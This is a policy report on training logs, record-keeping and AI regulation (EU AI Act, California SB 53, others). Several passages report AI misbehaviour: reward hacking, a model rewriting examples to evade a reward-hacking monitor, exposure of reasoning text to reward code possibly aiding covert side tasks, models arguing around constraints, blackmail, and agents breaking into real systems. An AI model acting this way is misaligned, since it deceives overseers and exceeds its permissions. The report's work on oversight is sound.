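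Training data can pass through several organisations before a developer uses it. The web text for Olmo 3 came from 104 collections by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web. For some of them, Ai2 used text that another research project, DCLM, had already extracted from the pages. Ai2's first round of filters then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. To explain why a given page is missing from the training data, an inspector might need records from Common Crawl, DCLM and Ai2. The data set that Ai2 published for the final training mix is a reconstruction of what the run used. Commercial developers also pay contractors to write or grade example answers, and the contractors may be the only ones who kept the instructions and the rejected drafts.

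According to Erben and colleagues, cloud companies hold data about customers' workloads that could help to estimate the size of a training run, though getting it may require new laws or voluntary cooperation. But when several jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of it each job used. A cloud company may also know that a customer rented 1,000 chips for a month but not which model the customer trained on them. The developer knows which model it trained, but it can't measure the computation behind answers it bought from someone else's model.

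People who later modify a model add their own records, and may use existing data in new ways. Ai2 built its OLMo 2 preference data partly from answers by its own fine-tuned model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applied the same data to many other models, so those answers came from a different model than the one being trained. It also shortened the examples to 2,048 tokens for some models. Both projects could accurately record the same data set name even though the training differed.

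A common format would help an inspector join such records once they arrived. Establishing that two organisations mean the same model or data set is harder. One solution is for both to record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. But recording a hash doesn't oblige a supplier to answer questions, and laws differ in how far they let regulators compel answers.

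### Why developers work this way

Much of this variety has sound engineering reasons. Reinforcement learning suits a different program from pre-training because the model has to write answers while it trains. Some of the separation may be temporary. Ai2's main training program covers every stage up to fine-tuning, and when Ettinger and colleagues described it, support for preference tuning and reinforcement learning was planned but incomplete. IQuest-Q1's developers, by contrast, let one reinforcement learning run use several agent programs, in several versions, at once. Restricting them to a single version would make the log tidier, but it would probably also make the model worse.

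Branching can also improve a model. In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), researchers mid-trained copies of a model separately and merged them. After fine-tuning, the better of two merged versions averaged 61.52 on a set of tests, compared with 61.11 for the best single branch. The branch that looked strongest before fine-tuning was not the strongest afterwards. With a smaller model, merging helped even when the branches differed only in how the software had shuffled the data. Developers compete over gains this small, and a rule that made every branch burdensome to document would discourage branching.

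Padovani and colleagues say developers also neglect record-keeping because it slows training, makes extra work for engineers and brings benefits late, if at all. Olmo 3 trained for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which cost $2.75 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Logging that slowed training by 1% would add about $27,500 to that run, and $5 million to a run costing $500 million. Ai2's program avoids most of the slowdown by collecting measurements in batches and writing checkpoints while training continues.

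Padovani and colleagues also criticise an earlier standard, PROV-ML, for allowing only three phases: data curation, data preparation and learning. Olmo 3.1 Think would fit only if all its training stages were recorded under "learning", which would hide the lineage a regulator wanted to see. A regulator could let developers choose their own tools and ask them to convert a defined part of their records afterwards. The conversion would take some staff time and would need checking, because it could introduce errors into the records without affecting the model.

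## What the records can tell a regulator, and what they cannot

A regulator should know what training records can show before asking for them. They are good evidence of how a developer made a model, but much weaker evidence about the model itself.

| Question | Useful records | How well they answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did training take? | Model size and token counts, or chip-hours | Well |
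| What share went to reinforcement learning? | Chip-hours for each stage | Well |
| Which data sources did training include? | The data mix and the data order | Well, for named sources |
| Did the developer follow the procedure it declared? | Configuration files, change history, samples of what the software processed | Well, if the declaration is precise |
| What can the model do? | Test scores of checkpoints | Poorly, unless somebody runs the model |
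| Will the model behave safely? | The model's attempts at training tasks, with their scores | Partly at best |

### Questions about the process

A developer can easily calculate training compute, the total number of operations, but outsiders usually lack the figures. According to Erben and colleagues, of the companies that had released a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) by 2025, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute.

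The share of compute that went to reinforcement learning is just as easy to find in the logs. Pre-training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 40,700 GPU-days. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took 4,704 GPU-days, about 12% as many. A regulator might care about this share because reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the scoring software fails to detect. A developer that doubled the share would give its model more chances to learn such behavior, even if total compute barely changed.

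Records can also show whether a named source went into training, provided they cover what the software loaded and not only what the configuration requested. An inspector with only Marin's corrected script, for example, would have missed the benchmark questions still in the cluster's copy of the data.

An inspector can check whether a developer followed its declared procedure only if the declaration was precise. For example, an inspector can test "we do not reward the model for its reasoning text" against the inputs of the reward software, but "we train responsibly" is too vague to test this way. These checks also assume that nobody has falsified the records.

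### Why settings do not reveal capability

Two developers could train identical networks with identical learning rates, one on chemistry papers and the other on film scripts, and their configuration files might differ only in the line that names the data. Even with the data, a regulator could not be sure how the trained system would behave. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that the same data set can produce a hiring system that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses the data.

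Compute is probably the most informative single number. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation of this form:

```
ln(score / (1 - score)) = constant + 0.79 x log10(compute)
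                          + release period + developer + remainder
```

For the highest-scoring models, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. This supports Erben and colleagues' advice to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators can then examine more closely.

The remainder in the equation makes compute a poor guide to any one model. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A factor of 41 adds about 1.27 to the left side of the equation, enough to separate a score of 35% from a score of 65%. On a mathematics test, the factor was 186. Some of these models were specialised, so part of the gap reflects what their developers wanted them to do, but a regulator could not learn this from compute alone.

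Predictions about specific tasks are even less reliable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that predicts how a larger one will perform. Scaling laws predict loss well, but average loss can hide large changes in one subject. If one token in 1,000 concerns chemistry, a model could learn enough chemistry to cut its loss on those tokens from 4 to 2, and its average loss would fall by only 0.002.

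*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. Scores followed such a curve on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Small choices in the set-up also mattered. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on another collection, C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

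*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stays the same. A developer who trains a family of models with one recipe could test the small ones first and use the results to predict how the larger ones will score. A regulator can't rely on this relationship when comparing developers that use different recipes and data.

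Better forecasts seem to require test results or the model itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy at earlier checkpoints and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional scaling law. A regulator could apply this method to records, but only if someone had tested the earlier checkpoints and kept the scores.

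In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 18 reasoning models read worked solutions to hard problems. At each token they measured how confident the model was about what would come next and how highly it had ranked the token that actually came next. A combination of these measures ranked the models on tests the researchers had held back, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking them by loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.36. The method takes little compute because the models only read and don't have to write answers. But it needs a copy of the weights, so an inspector couldn't apply it to ordinary logs.

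Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave out part of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues note that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now do more of their reasoning during use.

### Why a clean log does not mean a safe model

The best place to look for bad behaviour is the record of reinforcement learning, because it contains the model's attempts at each task and their scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the company's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes faults that this data would reveal from those it would not. If training rewards a model for cheating on programming tests, and the model later cheats for customers, an inspector can find the cause in the data.

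Other faults leave little evidence in the training records. A model can pick up a behaviour from pre-training text that later stages fail to remove. Anthropic believes this is why its models sometimes resorted to blackmail. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from examples that are harmless individually but unbalanced as a set. In theory, it could also hide its intentions and deliberately produce harmless-looking data.

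Monitoring software misses some faults in the data. Anthropic tested its monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. In one that it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. In another test, Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds to rewrite examples that the monitor had caught, and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of these examples dropped below the severe level. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real training, because it doesn't train models to evade the monitor.

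It is harder to predict how behaviour in training will carry over to real use. Anthropic saw some reward hacking in training before its staff began using Mythos Preview, but "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use". In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then argues its way around it. Software flagged mild forms in about 2.5% of training attempts for both Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos 5.1. But in simulated tests designed to provoke severe forms, Opus 4.6 averaged roughly 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, while Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6. A regulator who had only the training rates would have thought the two models equally prone to biased reasoning.

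### A mistake in what the reward software could see

Records are much better at exposing mistakes in the training process, including a recent one that bears directly on safety. Claude models write reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, which people and monitoring software check for signs of bad intentions. If a model's reward depends on this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does. Anthropic therefore tries to keep reasoning text away from the software that scores its models.

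In April 2026 the company disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning text in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

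Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may plausibly have affected their ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without being detected. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the transcripts with long reasoning, while earlier models succeeded in almost none. Nobody has shown that the error caused the increase.

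Anthropic presumably worked out the 8% and the three areas from a record of what the reward code received, or by reconstructing this from the code for each group of tasks. The update does not explain how the company found the error.

Outsiders who could only test the finished models would have had little chance of finding the error. Configuration files and loss curves would probably have looked normal too. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that checking 100 random samples of the exact reward inputs would likely have been enough to find it, if the person checking knew that reasoning text should not be there. If 8% of samples contain reasoning text, the chance that 100 random samples all lack it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000.

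Redwood, which researches AI safety, also describes an earlier error that exposed reasoning text in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A check of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning text in a sample and checks whether the reward changes. It thinks a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the proposed checks would work whether or not that account is right.

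An outside group has already helped with a similar problem. Redwood partly credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with clearing up a misunderstanding at Anthropic about whether the scoring process for Claude Opus 4 should have access to the model's reasoning text.

### How much inside access regulators need

METR is also among the strongest advocates of inside access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Among other things, they would try to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Tests can show that a model breaks into systems, but they are a poor guide to why it does so or whether the developer's planned fix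 addresses the cause.

Full access to training records may not be enough to explain why a model misbehaved. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had all its own training records but found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning involved.

Anthropic found a likely contributor to biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with a few tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with a model trained from the same mid-way checkpoint with a wider range of such tasks. That model averaged about 2.8 on the biased reasoning scale, while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic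 is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. Loss curves would not have revealed this. The comparison required a saved checkpoint and the means to continue training from it, which few regulators have.

METR's involvement helped even before its investigation began. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missed set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. Simple filters cut these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

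Cen and colleagues make a good case for relying mainly on tests of the finished model. They compare this to crash-testing a car, where the inspector learns how the car performs without understanding every part. In their view, testing the finished model gives an auditor the clearest answers, while access to the training procedure is the most likely to reveal trade secrets. They would still let auditors see carefully chosen parts of the rest.

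Testing depends on somebody thinking of the right test, though. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic re-created the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, but only after describing its surroundings as simulated. The model was right about that, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

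Detailed reporting can go out of date quickly, as its opponents argue. Erben and colleagues say that their own recommendations on measuring compute would probably have been different a year earlier, before several companies released reasoning models. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying the question, such as what information the reward software can access, and letting the developer choose which records to produce.

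Developers also have real trade secrets. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between models to methods specific to a company. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Confidential review can protect such methods. METR (2025) examined an Anthropic risk report before publication and found the company's redactions justified on balance. Reviewers with confidential access can still disagree with a company in public. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. Both reviews relied on Anthropic's cooperation, which a regulator could not take for granted.

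A regulator could also set rules for the company's conduct rather than for individual runs. Redwood's criticism of Anthropic suggests this approach, although it does not propose a law. Redwood suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them hid the reasoning text. A rule that made somebody responsible would continue to apply if the software or architecture changed, and regulators would not have to decide where one model's training ends and another's begins. But an inspector would still need samples from actual runs to find out whether the checks worked.

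In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support parts of each approach and describe their position as "trust but verify". They want more transparency about how companies acquire data, keep their models safe and secure, test them before release and affect the people who use them. They also favour third-party evaluations and legal protection for whistleblowers. They regard thresholds such as training compute as imperfect but often necessary, and would let regulators switch to a different measure if one stops working. Their key principles do not include handing over raw logs, and most of what they ask for concerns the company's conduct. Regulators would still need the records to verify some of it. For example, no test of the finished model can fully confirm a company's claim that it kept certain data out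 of training.

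## What the law asks developers to record and report

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires developers to routinely send their training logs to a regulator. Regulators mostly receive descriptions that developers write. The laws differ more in what regulators can obtain on request, and the European Union has the broadest power to make such requests.

### The EU's basic documentation

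The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises their developers. Each developer must keep technical documentation, and the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets its minimum contents. The items about training are:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (another word for weights);
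- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them;
- training compute, training time and energy use.

The reasons are useful because logs rarely contain them, but the annex doesn't name a single hyperparameter, metric series or checkpoint. The closest it comes is "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", which a developer could reasonably address in two sentences or twenty pages. "Parameters" presumably means settings or design factors here, although it means weights a few lines earlier, because nobody could explain the relevance of each of a trillion weights.

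Most large developers comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

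The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns the annex into a Model Documentation Form, which the Commission issues as a Word document. The form recommends a length for many answers. In the copy that IBF Solutions provides, the recommended length is about 20 words for the general description of the architecture and about 400 for the description of the training process. The form's example of a training description, which Dastra reproduces, describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word using the Adam optimiser, and then trains for ten passes over data on human preferences, but it gives no learning rate or batch size.

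For the invented run `demo-pretrain-03`, "a transformer with 32 layers" would be enough to describe the architecture. The 400 words could also include the peak learning rate, data seed, tokens per step and checkpoint interval, but the example suggests that none of them is required. Four hundred words take up about 2,500 bytes, while the measurements from the larger invented run, with a trillion weights, took up 160 GB.

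The form also has a field for model dependencies, where a developer lists any general-purpose models already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. This field would cover Ai2's use of a Llama model for Tülu 3, but not the unreleased intermediate models in the lineage of Olmo 3.1 Think. It probably would not cover a teacher model used in distillation either, since the student is not a modified version of its teacher.

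Developers don't send the completed form to anyone by default. According to the introductory note in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web copy of the same text, the AI Office must request it and may request only items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect it from unintended changes. This requirement doesn't cover the logs behind the documentation, so a developer that lost its metric series when Neptune shut down its service could still comply.

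Some open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they are among the most advanced. A developer such as Ai2, which publishes nearly everything, might therefore have to give the AI Office less documentation than one that publishes nothing. That seems reasonable, but it means the best-documented runs may never appear in the standard form.

Every developer must also publish a summary of its training data. Many had published little or nothing by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

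### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act puts further duties on the developers of a small number of leading models, which it calls models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how signatories can meet these duties.

Measure 10.1 of that chapter requires the developer to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and of how the model fits into larger systems. The developer must keep these for at least ten years after release and supply them on request. It must also keep track of its main decisions about risk, but it need not hold this information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request".

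This is practical for developers, but it leaves their records fragmented until somebody asks for them. According to the same chapter's introduction, information relevant to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers should document it beforehand.

The Model Report is the main document that the AI Office receives without having to ask. It describes the model's architecture, training method and data in general terms, and explains how they differ from those of the developer's other models. Most of the report is about risk. It gives the results of evaluations, describes the safety measures, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers must also report anything that changes the risks more broadly, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning text that has become harder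 for people to read.

Developers send the AI Office this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report should arrive by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report first. Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a list of changes. These reports would not help an inspector follow a training run in progress.

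One part of the Model Report consists of raw records. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and must supply a sufficiently large number of additional samples if the AI Office asks. These let the AI Office judge a test for itself instead of relying on the score. The chapter has no equivalent for training, such as five random samples of the reward software's inputs.

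The first report on a serious incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report with a root-cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident ends. Developers keep the documentation for at least five years. The analysis has to cover the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. Those factors could include training, but the chapter doesn't specify which training records to preserve.

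| Training record | Treatment under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words in the form; high-level in the Model Report; detailed on request for the most advanced models |
| Hyperparameters | Optional detail in a 400-word description of training |
| Data | Described in the form, with a public summary |
| Training compute | One total |
| Metric series, checkpoints, engineers' notes | Not listed; the Commission can ask for them if it needs them to check compliance |

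### The power to ask for more

*Article 91*, published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission ask a developer for its documentation "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. That could include loss curves, configuration files or a list of checkpoints. But the Commission must connect each request to a legal duty. For example, it could ask for token counts and chip-hours to check a compute figure, or for the data order to check a description of how the developer selected its data.

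A request must also state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR.

A second power lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

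Employee-level access is probably the closest EU law comes to letting an inspector open an experiment tracker. But the regulation grants access to a model, and a developer could argue that the logs of a finished run are not part of the model. Until a court or established practice settles the question, a request under Article 91 looks like the safer way to get training records.

### How the Commission has used these powers

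Both powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The Commission used the first on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of the most advanced models received additional questions. Euractiv explains that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

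The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety questions concerned protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, acting on outside safety advice and monitoring how people use the models. Some of the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

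OpenAI and Anthropic have since received requests about their agents' break-ins during the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

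The Commission has used the power widely, but mostly to ask how companies behave. No request for hyperparameters, metric series or checkpoints appears in the public accounts, though the Commission may have asked for more in its letters. It has not announced a fine under these rules, so nobody knows how it would treat a developer that answered a detailed question with a vague summary.

The incidents have also exposed a dispute about what the Act covers. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption applies to testing of this kind, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

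If the exemption is broad, the Commission will struggle to ask for training records from trial runs or from a large model that a developer trained and kept for internal use. Signatories of the Code are in a weaker position to object to such requests, because they have accepted that risk management covers development before release.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By then, some of the logs from those models will be several years old, and Article 91 does not require developers to keep records that the Commission has not yet requested.

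### The United States

American law requires developers to disclose much less about training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer releasing such a model must publish a report giving the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and publish a framework describing how they manage that risk. The law does not require developers to report a model's architecture, hyperparameters or training data.

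Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers unreleased models, which the EU's documentation form does not. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

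New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The law creates an office for this in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

The federal government has no general reporting law for AI training. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, when the models are nearly finished. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The administration has so far declined to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether developers provide any training records with the models.

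President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to a reporting system for training runs. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training activities, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and let the department ask follow-up questions. The department would have relied on written answers and would not have collected logs automatically. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never made the rule final.

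Investigators can demand more than any of these reporting rules require. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, and a lawsuit normally lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. Investigators could obtain raw training records through either a subpoena or a lawsuit, but only for the matter under investigation and usually after something has gone wrong.

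The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes a much more direct approach. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to supply, on request, materials that could include the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its architecture and training. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without complying. The bill has not become law, and even it would not require developers to deliver low-level records regularly.

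The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill, is mainly a prohibition. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Regulators would surely need some information about training runs to enforce the ban, because a developer could violate it without releasing anything.

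### China and South Korea

China's rules give officials broad power to request information about AI training. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. When the authorities inspect a service, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. It must also provide technical and data support, which could cover almost any training record. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service.

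South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand further material when it suspects a violation. As in Europe, the routine submission covers risk management, and the training run matters mainly because its compute determines who has to report.

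### Are summaries the default?

| Regime | Who reports | What | When | Form | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers, with exemptions for some open models | Technical documentation | On request | Standard form or equivalent | 10 years after release, under the Code |
| EU, most advanced models | Their developers | Model Report; serious incidents | By release; first incident report in 2 to 15 days | Written reports | 10 years for the documentation in Measure 10.1; 5 years for incidents |
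| California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | Safety framework, release report, summaries of internal risks, incidents | At release; about every 3 months; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Published documents and reports to the state | 5 years for redacted information |
| US federal framework | Volunteers | Access to models | Up to 30 days before release | Not public | Not public |
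| China | Companies offering services to the public | Algorithm filing, security assessment; explanations during inspections | Around launch; on request | Filings and explanations | No period for training records in the Interim Measures |
| South Korea | Developers above a compute threshold | Results of risk management | Under rules set by the ministry | Written results | No period in the Act |

Regimes generally collect summaries by default and low-level records on request. The EU, China and South Korea all follow this pattern, although for most general-purpose models in the EU, the AI Office doesn't receive even the summary until it asks. California's SB 53 requires summaries but creates no dedicated channel for requesting the records behind them, so the state has to rely on its general powers of investigation.

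The EU's Model Reports are a small exception because they include some raw material, in the form of random evaluation samples. This suggests that a regulator can routinely request raw material without receiving petabytes of it, by asking for a sample.

### Knowing what to ask for

A regulator can make little use of a power to request records if it doesn't know which records exist. Article 91 adds to this difficulty by requiring each request to specify the information sought. This protects developers from demands for everything they have, and it probably protects the AI Office from receiving more records than it can handle. But it requires AI Office staff to know enough about systems they have never used to specify what they need.

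Anthropic's reward error shows how much the wording of a request matters. If an official had asked about the company's training methods, the company would probably have described its policy accurately without revealing the error. Asking instead for samples of the reward software's actual inputs would have required the official to know that they existed, that somebody had kept them or could reconstruct them, and that they were worth checking.

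The Commission could avoid this problem by requesting records in two steps. It could first ask for an inventory of the runs behind a model, the systems that hold their records, how long the developer keeps each type of record, and who can explain them. It could then choose one stage of training or one incident and ask for particular files. An inventory contains few trade secrets, so a developer would have little reason to resist the first request. The inventory would count as "additional information" if the Commission could show why it needed it to assess compliance.

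WSGR reports that the AI Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and turns to formal powers if they fail. Article 91 also allows a structured dialogue before the Office requests information. These conversations seem the natural place to learn what a developer's records look like. But the developer also learns from them which records the regulator is interested in, and routine deletion may continue in the meantime.

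The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, but only in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It could hardly use them as a general instruction to keep logs. A duty to preserve a defined set of training records for a year or two would solve more of the problem and would cost little except for checkpoints, but no regime in the table imposes one.

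### Who may see the records

Confidentiality rules make developers more willing to hand over records, but they also keep regulators from pooling what they know. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion requirement makes it difficult to build a long-term collection of training records. If the AI Office collected loss curves to settle a question about one model, it could not simply keep them to compare with models released three years later.

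According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a national authority in the EU that needs details of a general-purpose model has to ask the AI Office to request them from the developer. The Code limits these requests to what the authority strictly needs for its supervision. This spares developers overlapping demands from 27 member states, but a national inspector investigating a hiring system, for example, has to explain to the AI Office which training details matter before seeing any of them.

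When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it checks whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also maintain secure systems and keep the information confidential. The rules on independence seem necessary, but they exclude many people who have recently worked with large training runs.

Confidentiality is less strict in formal proceedings, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, except for the authorities' internal documents and some of their other confidential material. They may not share the contents with the developer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do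 more harm than good.

If the Commission wanted to show that one developer's checks were unusually weak by comparing them with another's, the second developer would have to accept that experts hired by its competitor might read its records. It would therefore have a reason to supply as little detail as the request allowed.

Sharing across borders is harder still. Article 78 lets the EU exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. California may send incident reports to the federal government but must first consider trade secrets and security, and it exempts the reports from its public records law. The FTC can share investigative files with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. If one developer's model caused an incident in both Europe and California, regulators in each place could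 receive a report and still be unable to check whether the two reports agreed.

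## Training compute: turning logs into one reported number

Regulators who can't exchange files can still compare numbers if the developers calculated them the same way. Training compute is probably the most developed example of such a number. It reduces the records of a whole training process to one count of arithmetic operations, and the EU attaches legal duties to the result.

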